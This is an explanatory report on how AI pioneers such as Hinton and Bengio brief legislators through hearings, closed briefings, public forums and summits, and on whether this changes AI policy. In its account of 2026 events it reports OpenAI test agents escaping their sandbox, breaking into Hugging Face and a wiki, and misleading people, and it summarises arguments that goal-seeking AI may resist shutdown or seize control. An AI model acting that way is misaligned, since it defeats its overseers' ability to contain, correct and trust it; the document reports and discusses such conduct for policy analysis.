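# Hearings and public discussions with AI pioneers: how they inform legislators about AI risk, and whether they change policy

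## Who the AI pioneers are and how legislators hear from them

Since 2023, several scientists who laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence (AI) have gone to parliaments, congressional offices and international summits to warn that the technology could do grave harm. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are the best known of them. Yann LeCun, who is as much a pioneer as they are, thinks the most severe warnings are mistaken. Some of the meetings are televised live, while others leave no public record. It is much harder to find out what legislators learn from them, and whether any law changes as a result, than who attended.

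An AI pioneer is a researcher whose work made modern AI possible. Company executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic often address the same legislators, but they have products to sell and investors to satisfy, so it helps to distinguish the two groups.

### The four researchers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun spent decades developing artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for this work.

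Hinton is a British-Canadian professor at the University of Toronto. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* attributes his reputation to his work on neural networks and backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield. He left Google in May 2023, judging by Hemmadi (2023), *Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’*. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he left because he wanted to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton said at the time he regretted his life's work.

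Bengio teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the AI institute there. He is the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In 2025 he started LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design AI systems that are safe from the outset. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which recognise images by passing the same small filters over every part of a picture, and for years he led AI research at Meta. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. He has long argued that a machine which pursues a fixed objective is dangerous if people have stated the objective badly.

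In July 2023, Bengio reported that he and his fellow Turing laureates, Hinton and LeCun, all now expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023, prepared for a US Senate subcommittee). But Hinton thought researchers probably had the necessary ingredients already, while Bengio and LeCun thought the systems still lacked parts of reasoning, though Bengio suspected a breakthrough was near. LeCun has remained the sceptic among the three, and has long argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence by themselves.

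The pioneers disagree more about the size of the danger. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. Russell told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) is "comparable to playing Russian roulette" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). One chamber in six is about 17 percent, which falls within Hinton's range, but Hinton was giving a personal judgement and Russell was making a comparison, so neither number comes from a calculation. Bengio gave the senators no figure in his written testimony. He conceded great uncertainty about the most extreme risks but argued that their scale justified precaution. LeCun has dismissed talk of an AI takeover altogether.

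### The dangers they describe

Misuse is the simplest case, in which a person uses a capable system to cause harm. Bengio told the senators that changing a system's goal can be as easy as changing its instructions. An AI trained on molecular biology to design medicines can also help design a weapon. Such weapons existed before AI, but he worries about how many people, many of them without expertise, could now try to make one.

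Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Bengio compared setting a goal for an AI to drafting a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. If a capable system works out the steps towards a goal, staying on becomes one of them, even though nobody asked for that, because the system can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. This puts it in conflict with people who try to do so.

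*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts Hinton's example of an AI system given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a much smarter one would see that its makers cannot have meant that. This does not reassure Hinton, because a system that understands people's intentions may still take control from them if that is the quickest way to get things done.

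Hinton says that researchers are creating "beings". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that they are creating interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg goes too far in concluding that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right, because the carbon dioxide example requires a system that pursues goals effectively, whether or not it experiences anything.

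Hinton argues that employers will use AI to replace workers, raising profits while unemployment spreads. This would not require superintelligence, and he blames the economic system for it more than the technology. At a Toronto conference in June 2023, he also warned that AI systems might come to have "goals of their own" (Deschamps, 2023, *World entering 'period of uncertainty' as AI makes advances*). CTV News' *'Godfather of AI' shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans* lists six harms he named there. A legislator who listens to Hinton therefore hears several different warnings, some about the present and some about machines that do not yet exist.

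### Why legislatures rely on outsiders

Legislators vote on a wide range of subjects, but few have technical training, and they don't have many specialists to call on. The US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. When Hinton appeared before a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026, the Senate of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) listed twelve senators and two analysts from the Library of Parliament.

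The shortage is worse for AI than for a field like bridge safety, because companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and even specialists struggle to interpret it. Nat Purser, who works on US policy for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to see why they do what they do. A university researcher can read the technical evidence and has no model to sell, but may still not be neutral. LeCun's dissent shows that a legislator who picks a different pioneer may get a different answer.

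### The forms of contact

A hearing is a formal committee session with invited witnesses, questions from members and an official record. The Senate of Canada's *Meeting Detail* (2026), the notice for the Canadian session with Hinton, listed four witnesses and a live broadcast. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) is the transcript. Bengio had earlier appeared before the industry committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and the record of that session is also public, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

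A closed briefing is a private meeting between legislators and experts, with no sworn testimony or published record. Senators met technology executives this way in September 2023, according to AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence*. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, invited colleagues to another closed briefing on 16 September 2026, with the speakers announced in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). HuffPost Greece points out that outsiders know only what participants told reporters afterwards.

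At a public forum, a legislator and an expert speak before an audience but outside committee procedure. Sanders questioned Hinton on stage at Georgetown University in November 2025. *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025), an account in the student paper The Georgetown Voice, shows how the audience shapes such an event. One of the student organisers spoke of her worries about the job market, and Sanders and Hinton discussed mass unemployment, chatbots as companions and wars between robot armies. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes a larger forum, an all-day assembly in Washington that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organised for nearly 300 people.

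Summit sessions take place inside international meetings and reach ministers and heads of government more than ordinary members of parliament. IAPP's *AI Global Summits* (2026) counts four AI summits, in England, Korea, France and India. Dublin then hosted two more meetings. Technology leaders and a vice-president of the European Commission gathered there in October (Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026). In November, the leaders of the EU's 27 member states met there, with Hinton and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, as guests (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026). Before the leaders' meeting, AFP called it informal and expected no major decision (*A Dublin, les 27 débattent pour la première fois des dangers*).

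A written report can set out evidence and doubt at greater length than testimony allows, and staff can return to it months later, but legislators cannot question it as they would a witness. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Written reports and live discussion overlap in practice. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February 2026 session at which Bengio discussed that report alongside a panel that included Singapore's minister Josephine Teo.

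### What happened between 2023 and 2026

An attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, came up repeatedly in the discussions in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, could exploit a software flaw. The test environment should have isolated the agents, but they reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and misled people about what they had done. In August, OpenAI published its own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Ma, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and they had worked out for themselves how to collaborate.

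Hinton called the episode a "small Chernobyl". Sanders said that OpenAI had lost control of a model. In a speech quoted by Common Dreams, he added that Anthropic and Meta had since reported similar escapes. The incident fits the pattern Bengio had described three years earlier, in which a system reaches the goal people set by means they would have forbidden. It is weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would require far more capable systems and people who fail to contain them.

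By then, company insiders were also addressing public bodies. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*). On 5 October, the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed employees of AI companies (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. They will hold at least 54 Senate seats when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to the Long Beach Post's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*. The majority party chairs the committees and so decides which hearings take place. Members who could only arrange briefings and stage events in 2026 will be able to summon witnesses. However, President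 Trump can still veto bills and has warned that he may. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, had already unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency* reports that he raised the subject again on the Senate floor in early December.

The table lists these events and a few others from the same years, including a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction. Sanders cited that statement at a panel of American and Chinese scientists, which Broadband Breakfast described in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*.

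| Date | Event | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | Background | Hemmadi |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing | Committee record |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and executives rank extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority | Public statement | Broadband Breakfast |
| 25 July 2023 | Bengio and Russell testify before the same subcommittee | Hearing | Bengio |
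| 13 September 2023 | US senators meet technology executives and others | Closed briefing | AP |
| November 2023 | First AI summit, England | Summit | IAPP |
| Early 2024 | Bengio testifies before the Canadian House industry committee | Hearing | openparliament.ca |
| May 2024 | AI summit, Korea | Summit | IAPP |
| February 2025 | AI summit, France | Summit | IAPP |
| 18 November 2025 | Sanders and Hinton at Georgetown University | Public forum | The Georgetown Voice |
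| 20 February 2026 | Bengio discusses the safety report at the summit in India | Summit session, written report | Digital Watch |
| 26 February 2026 | Hinton testifies before a Canadian Senate committee | Hearing | Senate of Canada |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Background | OpenAI, METR |
| 15 September 2026 | "Pro-Human Assembly", Washington | Public forum | KPCW |
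| 16 September 2026 | Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra brief members of Congress | Closed briefing | Stan |
| 23 September 2026 | Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council | International briefing | Associated Press |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil their bill | Bill | PBS News |
| 5 October 2026 | New York City Council hears AI company insiders | Hearing | KSAT |
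| 14 October 2026 | Technology leaders meet in Dublin | Summit | The Irish Times |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Background | NPR |
| 13 November 2026 | EU leaders hear Hinton and Mensch in Dublin | Summit session | Stanciuc |
| Early December 2026 | Sanders quotes Hinton and Bengio in the Senate | Floor speech | UA.News |

### Attention, understanding and policy

When someone claims that one of these meetings "worked", the claim can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

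Attention is the time and notice that legislators give to AI, and it is easy to count in speeches, attendance and press statements. After the Georgetown event, Sanders complained in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that Congress was discussing AI far too little, so attention was clearly one of his aims. By September 2026, legislators were paying more attention. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers called for new rules within days of an Anthropic researcher's public warning. But a legislator can make such a statement without being able to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off.

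Understanding means that a legislator can give that explanation, can tell misuse from loss of control, and knows which points the experts dispute. Attendance figures don't measure this. According to Ma, Hinton said after the September briefing that one argument had resonated with lawmakers, a comparison with how the Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. But this is Hinton's impression of his own audience, and people can like an analogy without following the reasoning behind it.

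Policy changes when a government changes what it requires, funds or forbids. A bill only proposes such a change. Sanders and Casar did not need anyone else's agreement to unveil their bill. In December, AP found several bills and drafts in circulation but no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

Legislators who understand AI risk, or are alarmed by it, do not necessarily agree on policy. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, spoke one after the other at the Washington assembly, both alarmed about AI. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China to pause advanced development, while Bannon wanted Chinese nationals out of the laboratories. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that weekend that a moratorium would let China win the race, and KPCW reports that he thinks companies should police safety themselves.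 Johnson may understand the danger as well as Sanders does but fear something else more, in which case another expert briefing would not change his vote. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a legislature under that kind of pressure might pass a law whether or not its members had heard from Hinton.

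## Choosing the setting: open hearing, closed briefing or public event

US senators met outside experts about the Hugging Face attack at least twice in September 2026. On the 16th, Hinton and two other speakers briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. On the 30th, a Senate subcommittee held an open hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Because the hearing was open, Krishnan (2026) could report in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* which senator wanted AI companies to pay for the harm their agents cause, and which one thought the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable. The public has no such account of the briefing. But senators at the briefing could ask basic questions, such as what an AI agent is, without voters finding out.

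Organizers of such a meeting have to trade these things off. The table compares four settings, including the roundtable, a committee event where members and a panel talk less formally than in a hearing.

| Setting | Who can call it | Who attends | Record and outside checks | Naive questions | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hearing | The committee or subcommittee chair | Committee members of both parties, witnesses, press, public | Video and transcript, which anyone can check | Possible, but voters and opponents are watching | Members make speeches, and nobody agrees on a next step |
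| Closed briefing | Any member | Whoever accepts the invitation | Usually none, so outsiders rely on what participants tell reporters | Easiest to ask, at least in principle | One party stays away, and nobody can quote what the speakers said |
| Roundtable | Usually the chair | Committee members and a mixed panel | Depends on whether reporters can listen | Easier than in a hearing | The talk scatters over too many subjects |
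| Public forum | Anyone with a hall | The audience that the host attracts, often with few legislators | Video and press reports | The interviewer asks most of them | The audience already agreed |

### Who can call a meeting

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, could hold the 30 September hearing because he chaired the subcommittee, while Sanders, in the minority, could only invite people. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that in January the Democrats gain the power to subpoena witnesses, which means legally ordering them to appear or to hand over documents. Hinton and Bengio come to Washington without a subpoena, so the power matters more for questioning company executives and obtaining the results of their companies' internal tests. Outside scientists need those results to tell legislators more than the companies have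 chosen to publish.

Members who can't call an official hearing sometimes use the word for their own events. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, co-chairs the Monopoly Busters Caucus, an informal group of members. *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*, in News India Times, describes her event as a hearing with testimony from a former Meta employee and from a mother whose son died after following advice from ChatGPT. The witnesses may have been as good as a committee's, but a caucus cannot subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor. Common Dreams likewise announced Sanders's private briefing as a "bipartisan hearing".

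This loose usage makes hearings hard to count. Eric Michael Garcia, the Washington bureau chief of The Independent, was "aghast" that Congress had held almost none on how AI threatens national security, privacy and jobs, according to Common Dreams. But Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that Congress had held many roundtables, briefings and hearings on AI. Both may be right, since Curi was counting every kind of meeting about AI and Garcia only hearings about particular threats.

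The same problem affects Sanders's event with American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol in the first half of 2026. It was almost certainly not a hearing, but some automatically generated summaries seem to list it as one held by the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the host. He was the committee's ranking minority member and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, was the chair, so Sanders could not have called a hearing on his own. Anyone who cites the event as committee testimony won't find an official transcript.

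Sanders had a good reason to want Chinese scientists at his event. Speaker Johnson objects that a pause would help China, and a Chinese scientist can answer him more credibly than an American scientist with the same fears about AI. Still, scientists do not set their government's policy, and a legislator who distrusts Beijing may discount anything a Chinese researcher is free to say in Washington. The event would also have had to reach people who agree with Johnson. A committee hearing includes members of both parties by default, but a senator who hosts his own event has to persuade the doubters to come.

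### The briefing of 16 September 2026

Sanders invited the senators in a "Dear Colleague" letter, the usual way for one member to write to all the others. Curi published the letter's main points on 9 September. In the letter, Sanders referred to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, took the dangers of AI seriously. "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue", Sanders wrote. He promised some of the world's leading experts and set aside 4 to 5 p.m.

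Of the three speakers, Hinton was by far the most famous. Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ajeya Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, so she could use evidence she had examined herself to tell senators what the agents had done. Stan thought her presence might change what senators asked about. Two outside researchers, rather than any company's monitoring system, had discovered that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months. A senator who heard this might ask who is monitoring the systems instead of how capable they are.

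Stan also noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, and described the three speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written. That is true of money from AI products, but Tegmark's institute campaigns for restrictions. Sanders had spoken at its Washington assembly the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. The senators were therefore to hear from people who were independent of the industry but largely agreed with each other and with their host. None of them was there to argue LeCun's side, so a senator who wanted to hear the objections would have had to raise them personally.

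John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came to the meeting, according to an NBC News report the next day, as relayed by HuffPost Greece. Republicans held the Senate majority at the time, so an event that Sanders had called bipartisan reached almost none of the people who controlled the Senate's agenda.

Kennedy probably needed less persuading than any of his Republican colleagues. On the day of the expert briefing, he asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to build in a way to shut it down. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements,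 and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. If NBC counted correctly, Paul did not attend the briefing.

It's hard to say why Republicans stayed away. The midterm elections were seven weeks away. Sanders was preparing his superintelligence bill, while other senators were quietly gathering support for a milder bipartisan bill, as Semafor reported in the week before the briefing. Republicans could reasonably have expected an hour of arguments for Sanders's bill. If a Republican had also signed the invitation, other Republicans would have had one less reason to decline.

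After the meeting, Hinton told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that this would get out of control unless people slowed it down, according to NDTV Profit. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish report based on NBC's, includes comments from Sanders, who said he sensed a growing urgency among members of Congress, and Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, who said that people should control AI and never the other way round. Tegmark told Fox News Digital why he thought lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). These men were the host, two of his speakers and a member of the friendlier party, so an account from someone who had gone in unconvinced would be much more informative.

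Reports differ even on when Hinton gave the most widely quoted warning from that day, that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. NDTV Profit reports that he said it during the briefing, but HuffPost Greece reports that he said it on his way out. The difference matters for any later claim that senators heard the warning and ignored it.

An automatic summary on the HuffPost Greece page contains a worse mistake. In it, Hinton proposes a law on shutdown mechanisms and Paul objects to his proposal, as if the two had debated each other. Paul was objecting to Kennedy's bill, on the Senate floor. A transcript of the briefing would have made such mistakes easy to correct.

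### The AI Insight Forums of 2023

The Senate had tried closed sessions before, on a much larger scale. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023. He ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, which made them harder to dismiss as one party's project. The guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with union and civil rights leaders. Later forums covered narrower subjects such as jobs, elections and national security.

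In a speech that June, Schumer had said he did not want to rely on ordinary hearings because each member gets about five minutes for questions and members often ask about different things. He thought Congress would not arrive at good AI policy this way before the technology had changed again. His complaint about five-minute questions does not explain why the press had to stay outside, since a committee could hold a long discussion of a single subject with the cameras on.

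Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected at the time and still do. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they complain that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators while neither the public nor the press could assess the executives' claims. They add that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They say a guest list compiled by outside journalists showed an imbalance in who was represented, but they don't say what share of the guests came from industry.

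In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap for AI policy that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. Hickok and Rotenberg object that it focused on funding, had little on safeguards and mentioned data centres once. They also list proposals that had support from both parties but never became law, covering deceptive AI in elections, transparency in political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data. Schumer blamed Republicans, saying they had walked away from the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg answer that the closed sessions contributed to the failure, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed.

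That last claim is hard to support. Congress was holding open hearings on AI during the same period. Hickok herself testified before the House Oversight Committee in March 2023, and Bengio and Russell testified at another hearing that July. Yet Congress passed no law on the risks they described. If open and closed sessions preceded the same result, closed doors can't be the main explanation. The forums may still have done some damage by taking up months of senators' attention and leaving little that anyone else could use.

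### The dispute over closed sessions

Hickok and Rotenberg's argument about accountability is stronger. In June 2023, they and the youth organisation Encode Justice wrote to Schumer that if senators had identified risks in AI systems, the public should have a record of them. If an executive tells senators that a model is safe, or a scientist tells them that it could kill everyone, other specialists can correct the statement only if they know about it. Senators may lack the expertise to notice a mistake themselves.

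They offer as a model the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, where Rotenberg testified. The commission held public hearings even though it dealt with national security, but it also interviewed many people in private, including the president, and then published a long report with its sources. The example therefore supports combining private questioning with a public record better than it supports requiring everything to be open.

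The best argument for meeting in private is that members will admit what they don't know. Stan argues similarly that a private meeting removes some of the pressure to perform for cameras. He also says this pressure shaped the 2023 forums, which is odd because the press couldn't watch those either. If members do ask franker questions in private, outsiders can't confirm it, because these sessions leave no record of the questions.

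Members have asked frank questions with the press listening. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with executives, academics and people introducing AI at large companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Associated Press's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible rules in place.

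Reporters could name the members at this gathering and quote their questions, even though the headline calls it quiet. It seems to have been quiet mainly because the rest of Congress was busy with surveillance powers and the war with Iran. The members didn't need a closed session. They may have felt freer because few people were paying attention, or because a roundtable is less formal than a hearing.

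Crane also got an answer that Sanders's three speakers probably would not have given. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told him "I don't think it's going to kill us", then urged the government to fund AI safety research, Associated Press reports. AP names no AI pioneer among the panellists, so the panel was a poor place to learn why Hinton disagrees.

The roundtable also covered too many subjects. One member asked about pornographic images made from a person's likeness, another worried that an AI system might refuse to let the military use lethal force, and a third wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Each of these deserves an answer, but a panel that has to cover them all in one sitting can't take members through any argument step by step. An organiser who wants legislators to understand loss of control should make it the only item on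 the agenda.

Open hearings have a partly deserved reputation for speeches. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi covers a House hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" and finds that most of the talk was orchestrated rhetoric about winning against authoritarian states. He also found some excellent questions, which he took as a sign that members were becoming more aware of the issue. He worries about AI risk, so he may have rated questions about it more highly than others would. But the hearing was public, so anyone who doubts his judgement can check the questions.

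The "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September combined senators' speeches with expert testimony on the record. Hawley repeatedly argued that AI developers should be liable for faulty products, as other manufacturers are. The main expert witness was Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had investigated the attack. He told senators that agents can now finish tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting on capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators supported him. Krishnan writes that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

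By that measure the open hearing achieved no more than the closed briefing two weeks earlier, but it left a lasting public record. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said on the record that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by their White House pledge. A journalist can ask him next year what he did about it, and a researcher can check whether the senators who backed Painter went on to support a reporting law. A transcript published by Tech Policy Press shows Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on a House committee, mentioning at an earlier hearing on AI that some people had "posited existential risks". Researchers can compare her later statements with that one to see whether her view has changed.

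Closed sessions can also leave a record if the organisers want one. In early December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the company's general counsel were due to give transcribed interviews about how export controls on its chips might have been evaded, according to statements collected by Hendrix and Jackson. Investigators conduct these interviews in private and keep a word-for-word record. AP counted one private and one public session with Huang that week, and Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee could respond publicly to what he said there. The private session caused a dispute because members of the House Intelligence Committee were angry at being left out.

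Sanders could have answered most of the objections by doing much less than that. He could have published the speakers' slides and a list of attendees, and let the speakers repeat their main claims in writing. Hickok and Rotenberg made a similar request in 2023, when they asked Schumer to release the materials from his briefings. These steps would not reveal which senator asked what, so members could still admit ignorance in private while other scientists checked the speakers' claims.

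Hickok and Rotenberg want the majority leader in the new Congress to commit to a series of early public hearings with a clear timetable for legislation. They would invite independent scientists, workers, teachers, parents and people harmed by AI systems. They cite NBC exit polls from November in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That gives members a reason to be seen at such hearings, but also to perform for voters. A private session beforehand would let members and staff ask basic questions, leaving the hearing for claims that witnesses should have to defend in public.

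### Public events

A public forum lets a pioneer speak at length without a committee's permission. The Hoya, a Georgetown University student newspaper, reported that Sanders wanted his November 2025 event there with Hinton to provide the discussion of AI that he found lacking in Congress. The university's Institute of Politics and Public Service hosted the event, and members of the university filled Gaston Hall, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *AI* (2025).

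Sanders both interviewed Hinton and moderated the evening. He asked whether Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison were concerned about mass unemployment. "They should be but I don't think they are", Hinton replied, adding that they had not thought about who would buy their products if workers had no pay. Combs notes in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* that a report Sanders released the month before claimed AI could destroy 100 million American jobs in a decade. His question therefore invited Hinton to confirm something Sanders had already published. Hinton is an authority on neural networks, and an economist on stage could have asked how either man knew what would happen to employment.

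The audience was unlikely to push back. Students who fear for their job prospects, like the organiser in The Georgetown Voice, have good reason to listen to Hinton, but their reaction can't show whether his case would persuade a sceptical legislator. Sanders, the legislator on stage, already agreed with much of it. Applause is therefore very weak evidence that such an event worked. Better evidence would come from people who arrived with doubts and could say afterwards which doubts Hinton had answered.

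Hinton had a more useful audience in Chicago in July 2026, at the annual meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which state lawmakers, policy experts and lobbyists attend. *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he gave the main Tuesday morning session in a packed ballroom, in conversation with Paul Cutler, a Republican state representative from Utah. Hinton warned the lawmakers not to accept the big technology companies' case against regulation.

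Many people in that ballroom vote on bills, and several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not. Having a Republican interviewer made it harder to dismiss the session as a Democratic event. Because lobbyists were at the same conference, a legislator who found Hinton convincing could hear the industry's reply the same day. An organiser who can't get a committee hearing could copy this format by going to a meeting that legislators already attend and asking someone from the more sceptical party to put the questions.

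Teaching events for congressional staff are less visible than any of these. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI ran a boot camp for them in August 2026. The programme (Stanford HAI, 2026) includes lectures, a visit to a national laboratory and a breakfast debrief, which give a newcomer far more chances to ask basic questions than an hour with Hinton does. Fei-Fei Li, an AI pioneer who built the image collection on which Hinton's students demonstrated the power of neural networks in 2012, spoke at a dinner. Jensen Huang spoke at the same dinner, under the title "The New American Industrial Era". Staff who spend days with one host learn a good deal, but they also absorb that host's idea of which questions matter, and they then have to explain what they learned to a legislator who was not there.

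## Choosing the witnesses

Congressional staff also do much of the work of finding witnesses. They draw up a list of candidates, members of the majority party suggest names, and the chair decides whom to invite. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) reports that since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Anyone who wants a committee to hear Hinton or Bengio therefore has to persuade the chair or the senior member of the minority.

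A committee chair may call witnesses to inform the committee, or to support what the chair already intends to do. In September 2023, Senator Blumenthal, who then chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, thanked a panel of AI witnesses and said he could go down his legislative framework and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, quotes this as an example of testimony helping members to write laws. The testimony may have helped, but a senator who already had a framework would also welcome witnesses he could cite in its favour. *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), by the same political scientists, says that legislators choose witnesses to suit their goals.

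### Sixty years of witness lists

Ban, Park and You compiled records of 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 and their 755,540 witnesses, whom they sorted by employer. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses, while corporations, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17 percent. Think tanks and universities, which share a category, supplied only 8 percent, so an AI pioneer is an unusual witness.

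They also wanted to know who supplies "analytical information", meaning statements about a policy that evidence could prove wrong. They took House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 and listed keywords that tend to accompany analysis. Some came from a standard dictionary of words about thinking, others from the questions members ask when they want information. They then calculated what share of each witness's words were on the list.

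Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while religious representatives and citizens without an organisation scored lowest. The gap is modest, since an official uses roughly 32 more keywords than a citizen and the average witness speaks about 1,900 words. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the analysis, so a scientist who explains a mistaken forecast in technical language would score well. The mother who told Jayapal's caucus how her son died would probably score badly, even though no computer scientist could have told the caucus what she knew.

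Party interest affects who gets an invitation. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite relatively more officials, researchers and corporations before the chair has put a bill to them, when there is no position to defend. Once there is a bill, they hear more witnesses of more kinds, with a larger share from unions, trade associations and membership groups. These groups can tell members how the people affected will react, which helps members judge whether the bill can pass. A request for a committee to hear Bengio explain loss of control is therefore more likely to succeed before the chair has put forward a bill.

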